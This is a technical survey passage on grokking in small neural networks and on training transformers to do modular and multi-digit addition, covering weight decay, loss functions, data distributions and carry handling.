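Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other interventions, such as adding noise to the updates and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most of the other interventions. They generalised only when the learning rate was kept within a factor of about ten.

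*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied the weight decay of a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table. The delay here is the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 99% on the remaining pairs.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised within 400,000 steps | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
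| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Setting weight decay very low clearly lengthens the delay, but above 0.5 the differences in delay are probably noise. The study reports 5 as the best value for the transformer, but five repeat runs at that value had a mean delay of 50,800 steps, exactly the same as five runs with a weight decay of 1.

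A four-layer MLP trained with a different optimiser grokked over a narrower range of weight decay. Its mean delay fell from 220,000 steps to about 25,000 as weight decay rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. At 0.002 it could not fit even the training pairs within 60,000 steps, and grokking requires fitting them first.

### Depth, architecture and the size of vectors

That last result also explains why four-layer MLPs failed in all five runs in the systematic study, while most two-layer MLPs succeeded. The failures occurred at a weight decay of 0.002, where the four-layer networks did not memorise. Depth made the networks harder to train at that setting but did not prevent grokking, since four-layer networks with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0005 generalised in all five runs, after a mean delay of 45,600 steps.

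The comparison of architectures is also unreliable. Before the weight decay was tuned, transformers and MLPs had nearly the same delay (50,800 and 45,600 steps). Tuning cut the MLP's delay to 26,800 steps but didn't change the transformer's. Individual transformer runs varied so much that this 1.9-fold gap is weak evidence that transformers are inherently slower to generalise. The choice of activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, had a larger effect. At the setting where four-layer MLPs succeeded, networks with GELU, a smooth function, generalised about four times faster than networks with the usual ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero.

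Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, report much larger effects from a different kind of change. They trained a one-layer transformer much like Nanda and colleagues' on addition modulo 113, again using 30% of the possible pairs. They tested every combination of three changes: rescaling the vectors inside the network to length 1 after every layer, rescaling the output weights for each answer to length 1, and multiplying the logits by 10. The table gives the mean number of epochs until test accuracy passed 95%, with a weight decay of 1 throughout.

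| Output weights at length 1 | Logits times 10 | Ordinary vectors | Vectors at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| No | Yes | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | No | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | Yes | 9,420 | 820 |

In every cell except the top left, all ten runs succeeded within the limit of 50,000 epochs. Fixing the length of the vectors made generalisation 8 to 37 times faster. In the fastest combination, the logits must lie between −1 and 1, so with 113 possible answers the network can give the right one a probability of at most about 6%. It still learned to rank the right answer first for almost every withheld pair in 660 epochs. Exact answers evidently do not require high confidence, at least when the answer is a single token and one picks the highest-scoring token.

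The set-up in the top left cell is close to the one in which Nanda and colleagues saw all five runs generalise after roughly 10,000 epochs. The most visible difference is that the cell uses a learning rate of 0.0006 instead of 0.001, which also weakens the weight decay because the optimiser multiplies the two. Published delays therefore apply to particular settings, and any claim that a method speeds up grokking depends on the quality of its baseline.

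Passing 95% once is also a generous criterion. Hampton and colleagues trained two-layer networks to epoch 50,000. All 25 ordinary networks passed 95%, but 22 later fell back below it at least once, and 23 were above it at the end. They also tested a version with fixed lengths, embeddings initialised as sines and cosines, and no weight decay. This version reached 95% about eleven times faster and fell back below it in only 7 of 25 runs, but only 20 runs ended above 95%. It also failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, where ordinary networks could still succeed.

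### Memorising costs more as the data grow

The explanation with the best experimental support concerns how large a network's weights must be to memorise its training data. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit grows, so it pushes even a network that already answers correctly towards larger logits, which normally require larger weights. Weight decay favours smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two mechanisms both fit the training pairs, training with weight decay can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

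Memorising gets less efficient with every new pair, because the network has to store each one, while a general method handles new pairs without extra storage. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the general method is more efficient. Grokking happens above that amount if the general method also takes longer to learn, because the network memorises first and switches later.

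Varma and colleagues tested the account on addition modulo 113. They measured memorisation by itself by training networks on random answers, which leave nothing to generalise. As the number of training pairs grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that used the Fourier algorithm did not.

The account also predicts that a network that has already generalised will go back to memorising if training continues on fewer pairs than the critical number. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table and then on small subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even though the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The account predicts this too, because the strength should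 affect how fast the network switches but not which mechanism is more efficient.

Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs and then generalised completely, so a network described as "never" generalising may not have been trained for long enough. Nanda and colleagues' network failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs on 20% of the table, which is about 2,550 pairs, more than any of these runs had.

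Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they looked for it, and the other explanations I have seen proposed for these networks do not easily account for it.

It is the best reason to accept their account for networks with weight decay. They do not explain why the general method takes longer to learn, even though the delay depends on this difference.

### Features that move late

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that generalisation comes late because a large network's weights move so little early in training that it behaves like a kernel method, a model that learns only how to combine features fixed in advance. They prove that such a model can't learn modular addition from a small share of the addition table.

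The proof relies on the tokens being labels that carry no numerical information. Shuffling the labels of the residues produces a different table, but nothing in a randomly initialised network favours the real table over a shuffled one. Features chosen before seeing the data must therefore serve all the tables equally well, and there are too many tables for fixed features to fit from few examples. For some constant *C*, any kernel method of this kind trained on fewer than *Cp*² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

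A network that can change its features needs much less data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, about *p*^(5/3) pairs suffice, up to logarithmic factors. This holds if training finds a solution that separates right from wrong answers by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. The share of the table required shrinks as *p* grows, unlike the share the kernel method needs.

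The lower bound applies only to squared error. A model can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first, so Mohamadi and colleagues leave the corresponding result for accuracy open. The theorem also doesn't determine whether 30% of a table modulo 113 is above or below the bound.

Their experiments support the mechanism more directly. If the starting weights are very small, the network has to change its features before it can fit even the training pairs, so the delay should vanish. It did, although training became slower overall. With ordinary starting weights, the features changed little until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed a great deal.

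Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already linked the delay to the size of the weights in *Omnigrok*. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when they are in a middle range. A network whose weights start above that range therefore fits the training data long before its weights shrink into it. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

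Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, dispute the idea of a late switch. They separate a network into its last layer, the readout, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. They tracked the representation by measuring the smallest number of dimensions it can be randomly projected into while keeping the different answers separable, where a smaller number is better. On modular addition, permutations and a third task, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. The representation was improving all along, but the readout adapted faster, and in a direction that favoured the training examples.

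This contradicts a strict version of the kernel account, in which features start to change only when test accuracy jumps. It is consistent with the measurements of Mohamadi and colleagues, who saw the features change after the network had fitted its training pairs, which can happen thousands of epochs before the jump. The circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues describe also happens between the fit and the jump. The evidence fits a gradual change that begins well before it shows up in test accuracy.

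Chou and colleagues also re-examined one of the image examples from *Omnigrok*, a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with greatly enlarged initial weights. Its representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and its final accuracy was about 80%, whereas a simple classifier reaches nearly 98%. They regard the delayed generalisation in this example as a side effect of a bad training recipe. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation even in linear regression, where the features never change, so neither late feature learning nor slow representation learning can explain every case.

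### Which pairs the network sees

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, compare two regions in the space of possible weights, one where the loss is low on the training pairs and one where it is low on the test pairs. If the regions overlap only partly, training can enter the first and take a long time to reach the overlap, whereas no delay is possible if they coincide.

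This explanation comes close to restating that a network can fit its training data without generalising, and the regions can't be measured directly in so many dimensions. But the picture led to an interesting experiment. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, a random half of the table contains the mirror image of about half of the withheld pairs. Tian and colleagues instead kept each pair and its mirror image on the same side of the split. With only this change, and the same number of training pairs, a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 97 no longer did so in any of ten runs.

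Tian and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical number of examples. It could equally mean that a pair and its mirror image should count as one fact. Counted that way, a random half of the table covers about 75% of the facts, while the mirrored split covers 50%, about the same as a random 30% of the table. When Tian and colleagues varied the two kinds of split separately, grokking appeared at nearly the same coverage in both, somewhere between 64% and 70%. This agrees well with the idea of a critical number of distinct facts.

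Their networks had no weight decay, which probably explains why the threshold was so high. With weight decay, the networks in the systematic study learned the same table from a random 20% of it.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks without weight decay often get stuck before they generalise. After a network has fitted its training pairs, the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy further is to scale up all the logits, which doesn't change its answers. In the common 32-bit number format, adding a positive number below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, the wrong answers' contributions to the softmax sum are therefore lost to rounding. The computed loss is then zero, and the example almost stops affecting the weights.

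On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. If so, a network without weight decay should be able to generalise once the softmax is repaired, and Prieto and colleagues report that it does. They also obtained faster generalisation by removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights. This account explains why learning stops, but does not by itself explain why continued learning leads to the general method.

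### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation. In the run without regularisation, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the Fourier algorithm never began to form. Varma and colleagues' explanation depends entirely on weight decay.

The run that made grokking famous used no weight decay. Power and colleagues trained that network on half of the table, rather than 30%, and it generalised after nearly a million steps. *Grokking modular arithmetic* also reports grokking without any regularisation, in a simpler network. Tian and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that grokking can happen without weight decay, because their transformer used dropout, which Nanda and colleagues found can replace weight decay. Hampton and colleagues report the fastest case. When they fixed the vectors and output weights at length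 1 and multiplied the logits by 10, all ten networks generalised without weight decay, after 1,240 epochs on average. When they fixed only the vectors' length and let the output weights grow, none of the networks generalised.

Weight decay is therefore not necessary. The fast cases all limit how far the network can lower its loss by growing its weights, whether through weight decay, fixed lengths or a changed softmax. Without such a limit, generalisation is slow or needs more data, and it may not arrive before the experiment ends. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete here. They suspect that gradient descent itself weakly favours efficient solutions. This would add to the effect of weight decay and explain why the delay grows as weight decay shrinks. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it.

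### What a different loss does to the delay

Replacing cross-entropy with squared error does not remove grokking, although the growth of logits under cross-entropy may cause part of the delay. Squared error has a definite target for each output, so exceeding the target does not reduce the loss. *Grokking modular arithmetic* still observed the delay with squared error, and so did Mohamadi and colleagues, who could again eliminate it by shrinking the starting weights. Features that change late can delay generalisation under either loss.

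The harmonic loss goes further, since it replaces the softmax as well. Each possible answer has a learned point in the space of the network's last hidden vectors, and the probability of an answer depends on how close the hidden vector is to its point. If *d*ₖ is the distance to the point for answer *k*, the probability of *k* is

*d*ₖ⁻ⁿ / (the sum of *d*ⱼ⁻ⁿ over all answers *j*)

where the exponent *n* is a setting. The loss then follows from the correct answer's probability as in cross-entropy. Suppose that there are three answers, with distances 1, 2 and 2, and that *n* = 2. The nearest answer gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 67%. Doubling all the distances leaves this unchanged, whereas doubling all the logits in a softmax makes the network more confident. The loss reaches its minimum when the hidden vector lands on the correct point, which takes only finite weights.

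Baek and colleagues, who introduced the harmonic loss, found that networks trained with it needed less data to generalise and showed less grokking than networks trained with cross-entropy, according to the summary in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026). The later paper's own experiments, on images and text, replace the ordinary distance in the loss with others, such as the angle between vectors. They do not test the delay in generalisation on modular addition, but Hampton and colleagues' fastest networks also score answers by angle.

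The harmonic loss uses distances between points in the output layer, not between the numbers they represent. The points for 13 and 14 can lie anywhere, since nothing in the formula makes them close. The loss's effect on grokking must therefore come from the geometry of the output layer rather than from numerical order. A numeric-aware loss can also change the size of the logits and the updates as a side effect, so an experiment meant to show that numerical distance helps should include a control with the same form of loss but the numbers in shuffled order.

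### Grokking in language-model pretraining

A visible jump is less likely in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The small networks in these experiments train on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, while a language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, so it has no fully memorised training set from which a delay could begin. Real text is also unpredictable, so the language model's loss can't approach zero, whereas the training loss of Tian and colleagues' transformer fell another tenfold after it had every training pair right.

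Another reason, from Varma and colleagues, is that modular addition has one memorising solution and one general solution with nothing in between, which produces a sharp transition. Predicting text, by contrast, takes many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Even if some of them replaced memorised answers late and suddenly, the average loss could still fall smoothly. Chou and colleagues also note that clean examples of grokking typically do not arise in ordinary training, and that researchers use unusual settings to produce them.

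A model could still grok a single skill during pretraining. For example, it could memorise many common sums long before it learned to add. Detecting this would require knowing which sums were in the training text and testing the model on others at many points during training. A sudden rise in a benchmark score is not enough, because it doesn't show that the model had already memorised the relevant examples. It is also unsafe to assume that more training on a small data set will eventually bring generalisation. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, continued training on too few examples destroyed an ability the network already had.

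## Adding many numbers modulo q: the roles of data and of a circular loss

The networks discussed so far added two residues, so every possible question fitted into one table and they could train on a good share of it. Sixteen residues modulo 257 give about 3.6 × 10³⁸ possible questions, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Before 2025, the best result for more than two terms was in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which reached six terms with moduli of only 11 and 23. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reached 128 terms and moduli up to 974,269, although it counted close answers as correct. It changed both the training data and the loss. The new loss takes account of the distance between residues, so the paper's ablations directly test whether such a loss helps. The interest in large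 sums comes from cryptography, where some new encryption standards rely on a noisy version of this problem being hard.

### Why each extra term makes the sum harder

A network that correctly adds only fifteen of sixteen terms modulo *q* does no better than guessing. The missing residue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *q* − 1, so the right answer is too. In ordinary addition the same network would be fairly close, missing by at most 256 on a sum of about 2,000.

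Modular addition is harder to learn than ordinary addition because the sum wraps around the modulus. Ordinary addition is a linear function, which networks learn easily. The sum of two residues wraps at most once, but the sum of sixteen residues modulo 257 wraps up to 15 times, most often seven or eight, and the sum of 64 wraps about 32 times. Saxena and colleagues counted how many training examples a network needed to reach 90% accuracy modulo 3,329. With uniformly random residues, it needed 4.5 million for six terms, 12.85 million for twelve and 51.1 million for fifteen, and it never reached 90% for eighteen.

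The circuit can also become much larger. The two-term networks multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, so a sum of *N* terms requires multiplying *N* waves. In the two-layer networks of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, each hidden unit produces the wanted product along with a number of unwanted ones that grows exponentially with *N*, and the network needs exponentially many units to average these out. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove a similar requirement for a class of two-layer networks. They also construct deeper networks that add neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on, which handle 128 terms in seven steps. A compact solution therefore exists when the network is deep enough, but it is difficult to get training to find it.

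### Parity, the simplest case

With *q* = 2, the task is to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the answer.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a harder version, in which only an unknown subset of the *d* bits counts. Their network could represent every such parity, but at around 30 bits its accuracy stayed at chance, because the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, barely depends on which subset is the right one. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single direction of change in the weights can correlate noticeably with more than a few of the 2ᵈ candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for every architecture, the variance of the gradient across the candidates is at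 most *G*²/2ᵈ, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion.

It does not apply directly to a sum of all the inputs, because there is no unknown subset to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

Even parity is difficult for transformers, though. Attention averages over positions, so each of *n* bits has an influence of only about 1/*n* unless a later step amplifies it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, can amplify it, but also amplifies the effect of small changes in the weights. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that on long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity substantially changes its answers, so the solution sits in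 a very narrow minimum of the loss. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) shows that such solutions exist by constructing one.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that, for long enough inputs, the weights that compute parity have zero volume in the space of possible weights. But the same result holds for the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn well at ordinary lengths according to Hahn and Rofin, so I would not read the theorem as a prediction about strings of a hundred bits.

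In practice, changing the training data is enough at these lengths. When Saxena and colleagues trained a transformer only on strings of 256 bits, it got 50.2% right. When they mixed in shorter strings, while still favouring long ones, it got 99.4% right on the full 256 bits. They used no distance-based loss, and one could hardly have helped, since with two residues every wrong answer is equally far off.

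A change to the loss can also help if it adds information about the calculation. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update when the loss also covers the parities of intermediate groups of bits and the network receives the correct earlier steps. A distance-based loss gives smaller penalties to closer final answers but adds no information about the intermediate steps.

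### The angular embedding and its loss

*SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the angular embedding because its moduli were too large to give each residue a token. The embedding represents residue *t* as the point on the unit circle at angle φ = 2π*t*/*q*. A learned linear map turns the point's two coordinates into the longer vector that the transformer processes, and another turns the transformer's output back into a point (*x*′, *y*′). The predicted residue is the one whose angle is nearest to that of (*x*′, *y*′).

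The two-term networks found several such circles for themselves, whereas the angular embedding supplies only the one with frequency 1.

The loss is the squared distance between the predicted point and the correct point (*x*, *y*):

(*x* − *x*′)² + (*y* − *y*′)²

If the prediction lies on the circle at angle φ′, this becomes

(cos φ − cos φ′)² + (sin φ − sin φ′)² = 2 − 2 cos φ cos φ′ − 2 sin φ sin φ′ = 2 − 2 cos(φ − φ′)

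because each squared cosine and the matching squared sine add up to 1. The loss depends only on the angle between prediction and answer. Modulo 257, if the answer is 0, predictions of 1 and 256 both cost about 0.0006, while 128 costs almost the maximum of 4.

The circular loss avoids the problem that ordinary distance has at the ends of the range, but it barely penalizes errors of a few units when *q* is large. For small angular differences, it is roughly (φ − φ′)². Modulo 974,269, an answer that is off by one has a loss of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives training almost no signal to correct it.

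### Collapse to the origin

Nothing in the squared error forces the prediction onto the circle. Suppose the network knows nothing yet and outputs points at distance *r* from the centre, in directions unrelated to the answers. If θ is the angle between prediction and answer, the loss on one example is

1 + *r*² − 2*r* cos θ

The cosine averages to zero over all angles, so the expected loss is 1 + *r*², which is 2 on the circle and 1 at the centre. The network can therefore halve its loss by shrinking its output to zero, without learning any arithmetic. This happens because, without better information, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, and the average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre.

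The derivative of the loss with respect to the angle is 2*r* sin θ, so the gradient that turns the prediction in the right direction shrinks as *r* does. Each example's gradient still moves the prediction towards that example's answer, but these gradients cancel unless the network can already distinguish the examples.

*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena et al., 2026) shows that collapse is a danger only at the start of training, because the shrinking stops once the network can partly predict the angle. If its angular errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the expected loss at radius *r* is 1 + *r*² − 2*r* sin(ε)/ε, which is lowest at *r* = sin(ε)/ε. The best radius is 0.64 when errors range up to 90° either way, and it approaches 1 as the errors vanish.

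To prevent it, Saxena and colleagues add the term

α(*r*² + 1/*r*²), with *r*² = *x*′² + *y*′²

which grows without limit at the centre and is smallest on the circle. They set α to 10⁻⁴ for ordinary sums. The term is gentler than it looks. With the more general penalty α*r*² + β/*r*², Alfarano and colleagues calculate that the expected loss of a network that knows nothing is lowest where *r*⁴ = β/(1 + α). With α and β both 10⁻⁴ this gives a radius of 0.1, so the output still shrinks a long way but does not reach zero. They also tried α = 0 and β = 1, which holds the radius at exactly 1. That setting did no better than α = β = 0.1, where the radius is 0.55.

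Dividing every output by its length also rules out collapse. *Learning Continuous Rotation Canonicalization with Radial Beam Sampling* (2022) does this with the same circular loss to predict how far an image has been rotated.

The added term contains no numerical information, because it depends on the distance from the centre and is the same whichever residue is correct. It removes a bad place for training to settle, which is a side effect of the circular loss, but this does not guarantee that training can find the solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a model in which no bad local minimum obstructs learning parity, but gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps.

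### Testing the loss against the data

Saxena and colleagues' other change was to add sparse examples, sums in which many of the terms are zero. They draw a number *n* with probability proportional to 1/√(*N* − *n* + 1), fill *n* of the *N* terms with random residues, and set the rest to zero. For *N* = 16, about 15% of the examples have all sixteen terms filled and about 4% have just one, which is then the answer. Uniform sampling almost never produces such easy cases. The test examples are still sampled uniformly.

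They trained a four-layer transformer on 10 million distinct examples, ten times each, and counted a prediction as correct if its error was within 0.5% of *q*. Modulo 257, this accepts an answer that is off by one. At *N* = 16, accuracy was 1.2% with uniform data, about chance, and 99.8% with sparse examples added. At *N* = 128, it rose from 1.3% to 96.1%. At *N* = 16, a baseline with uniform data and plain squared error also scored 1.3%, so the circular loss did not improve accuracy without the sparse examples.

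Keeping the sparse data and changing only the loss made much less difference:

| Loss | 16 terms, *q* = 257 | 16 terms, *q* = 974,269 | 32 terms, *q* = 257 | 32 terms, *q* = 974,269 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error with the extra term | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Squared error alone | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 99.5% | 96.4% | 98.5% | 91.0% |

The extra term is irrelevant in these settings. The circular loss beats cross-entropy, clearly so for the largest modulus, where there are only about ten distinct training examples for each possible answer. But the comparison measures how close predictions are to the right answer, which favours a loss that rewards closeness, and Saxena and colleagues do not report exact matches for it. They also found that the network trained with cross-entropy had learned a bell-shaped distribution around the right answer, with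 a spread of about a hundredth of *q*. It had learned the numerical order even though its loss did not include that order, possibly with help from circular inputs.

The extra loss term matters in Saxena and colleagues' hardest task, where the sum includes only a few of the inputs and the network has to discover which. The theorem about unknown parities describes this situation. With six relevant inputs among 64, there are about 75 million possible choices. Saxena and colleagues ran 20 random starts for each of twelve settings, using a stronger extra term (α = 10⁻²). The network found the right inputs in 34 of 240 runs, or 10% to 20% of the runs in each setting, compared with 0 of 240 using squared error alone. The effect is therefore real, though most runs still failed. With only three relevant inputs among 64, squared error alone was enough.

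A network trained on 64-term sums mastered the examples with few non-zero terms before the full ones. Curriculum learning, which trains on easy examples first and then on the whole set, worked nearly as well as using the whole set from the start for 16 terms. It was much less reliable for 128 terms, with 85.1% on average against 95.8% modulo 257. Repeating examples also helped. With 128 terms and a budget of 100 million training examples, ten passes over 10 million gave 96.1%, while a single pass over 100 million gave 91.5%.

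Sparse data also helped with products. Saxena and colleagues used standard tokens for these because ordinary distance on the circle does not suit multiplication. With sixteen factors, 98% of answers modulo 257 were off by at most 1% of *q*. Modulo 3,329, only 3% of answers were that close, which is barely above chance.

### An auxiliary modulus

Sparse examples make the training inputs unlike the test inputs. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, keep the inputs the same and change the target. For each example, with probability *r*, the network has to predict the sum modulo *Kq* instead of modulo *q*. They chose *K* between 4 and 9 and *r* between 0.1 and 0.4 by a search on a small data set.

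Suppose eight residues modulo 97 add to 389. The sum wraps four times and leaves 1. With *K* = 5, the auxiliary modulus is 485, so the sum does not wrap and the target is 389. The inputs are the same uniform residues in both cases.

With tokens, this means enlarging the vocabulary from *q* to *Kq* possible answers and training with cross-entropy. At test time, only the first *q* answers count. With the angular embedding, each residue gets a second pair of coordinates for the larger modulus, and the network outputs a second point. The table gives exact-match accuracy after training on a million examples.

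| Terms and modulus | Tokens, sparse data | Tokens, auxiliary modulus | Angular, sparse data | Angular, auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, *q* = 97 | 1.1% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| 16, *q* = 257 | 0.4% | 21.7% | 63.8% | 99.4% |
| 32, *q* = 97 | 1.0% | 62.2% | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| 32, *q* = 257 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 44.9% | 88.5% |

The auxiliary modulus raises exact accuracy even with tokens and cross-entropy, a loss that ignores the distance between numbers. Switching from tokens to the angular version helps a great deal under both methods, which is good evidence for giving the network the circular structure in some form. But the switch changes the inputs, the output and the loss together, so it doesn't show how much the loss contributes.

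Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the success of both methods to a lower average number of wraps. The sparse data reduce this number by about a third, and the auxiliary modulus multiplies it by 1 − *r* + *r*/*K*, or 0.75 for the values they used with sixteen terms modulo 257. This can't be the whole explanation, because Saxena and colleagues found that networks learned about as well as with zeros when the empty places were filled with another fixed number, such as 160 modulo 257. Each 160 adds more to the sum than an average random residue does, so these examples wrap more often than uniform ones.

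Variation in the number of wraps between examples may matter more. Fixed filler leaves fewer terms that vary. With sixteen terms and *K* = 6, about 96% of sums wrap exactly once modulo 6 × 257, so the auxiliary target is nearly always the plain sum minus 1,542, which is a linear function. Modulo 257, the most common number of wraps occurs in only about 31% of sums. Neither paper tests this idea.

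The auxiliary modulus's advantage over sparse data also depends on the training setup. Kikuchi and colleagues ran their main comparison without dropout. When they varied the architecture for eight terms modulo 97, using tokens, the auxiliary modulus did better in 14 of 16 configurations, but the best result, 98.5%, came from sparse data with dropout. They also gave both methods only ten passes over the data. With a million examples, 128 terms and *q* = 257, their networks trained on sparse data got only 5.0% of answers within 5% of *q*. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, a hundred passes over a million sparse examples put 92.7% of answers within 0.5% of *q*. Much of the apparent reduction in data may therefore be a reduction in training time.

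### Close answers and exact ones

In their main comparison, Kikuchi and colleagues report that 97.0% of answers fall within 5% of *q* with the auxiliary modulus, against 9.5% with sparse data. Here *q* = 974,269, so the margin is about 48,700 either way. Guessing would score 10%, so the networks that scored 9.5% had learned nothing useful. The abstract gives these figures for 64 terms and 100,000 examples, but the results table lists them under 128 terms and a million examples. For 64 terms and a million examples, the table gives 97.8% against 55.8%.

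A tolerance that grows with *q* also hides the effect of the modulus. On the circle, adding sixteen angles is nearly the same problem for every large *q*, and Saxena and colleagues' accuracy within 0.5% of *q* hardly changes between 257 and 974,269. An exact answer requires an angle accurate to within half a step, and the steps get smaller as *q* grows. For 64 terms, the exact-match accuracy of the angular networks with an auxiliary modulus fell from 97.4% modulo 97 to 81.1% modulo 257 and 53.8% modulo 433. Modulo 257, 98.1% of the same method's answers were within 5% of *q*. Kikuchi and colleagues report no exact matches for the larger moduli.

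## Adding written numbers: digits, carries and longer inputs

In written addition, each digit of the answer is its column's total modulo 10, and a total of 10 or more produces a carry into the next column. A transformer that adds written numbers therefore has to work out the carries and find which digits belong to the same column. Neither problem arises when each residue is a single token. Between 2023 and 2024, small transformers went from unreliable three-digit sums to nearly perfect 200-digit sums. Researchers kept ordinary cross-entropy and changed the order of the digits, the training examples and the way the network marks positions.

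### A carry that runs through every column

The sum 4,997 + 5,002 is 9,999, while 4,997 + 5,003 is 10,000. Raising the last digit of one input by one changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1. In the second sum, 7 + 3 produces a carry, and the other three columns (9 + 0, 9 + 0 and 4 + 5) each total 9, so each passes the carry on. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to work out this whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

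Long carry chains are rare in random data. Two random digits total 9 one time in ten, so the chance that three given adjacent columns all total 9 is 1 in 1,000, and for five columns it is 1 in 100,000. A network can therefore score well on random tests without handling long chains, and random training data give it little pressure to learn them.

If a network adds 4,997 and 5,003 and gets the units digit right but drops the carry, it answers 9,990 instead of 10,000. Like 3,999 for 4,000, this answer is close in value but wrong in most digits.

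### Writing the answer backwards

Lee and colleagues prove that an algorithm that writes the most significant digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start. If it starts with the units, each step needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous column.

The reversed answer does not contain the carries, so the network has to recover them. If the digits in the previous column total 10 or more, there is always a carry, and if they total 8 or less, there never is. If they total 9, the answer digit just written shows whether there was a carry, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains for 32-digit sums. A 0 means that a carry came in and was passed on, and a 9 means that none came in. Each step therefore depends on at most five digits (two from the current column, two from the previous one and the answer digit just written), however long the chain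 of carries is.

In the 2023 experiments by Lee and colleagues, accuracy on three-digit addition levelled off slightly above 85% when sums were written normally, even with 10,000 training examples. When they reversed only the answer, so that 128 + 367 gave 594, accuracy jumped from almost zero to nearly 100% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Adding a scratchpad, which spells out the digit and carry for each column, reduced the number of examples needed to about 2,000, and a more detailed scratchpad reduced it to 1,000. Scratchpad examples are much longer, though, so the reduction in training text is smaller than the reduction in examples.

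Lee and colleagues compare the sudden jump in accuracy to filling in a table. A table of all sums *i* + *j* has rank 2, so a small share of its entries determines the rest. For numbers below 100, a standard table-completion algorithm and the network both started to get nearly everything right at about 1,500 examples. Unlike the algorithm, the network can also fill rows that have no entries. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers from the training data, the network trained with reversed answers still got essentially every sum right, including those with the missing numbers. When they instead removed the digit 5 from the units column only, accuracy on sums with a 5 in that column fell to 66%, so the network had applied only part of what it learned about 5 in other columns.

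### Carry circuits in small networks

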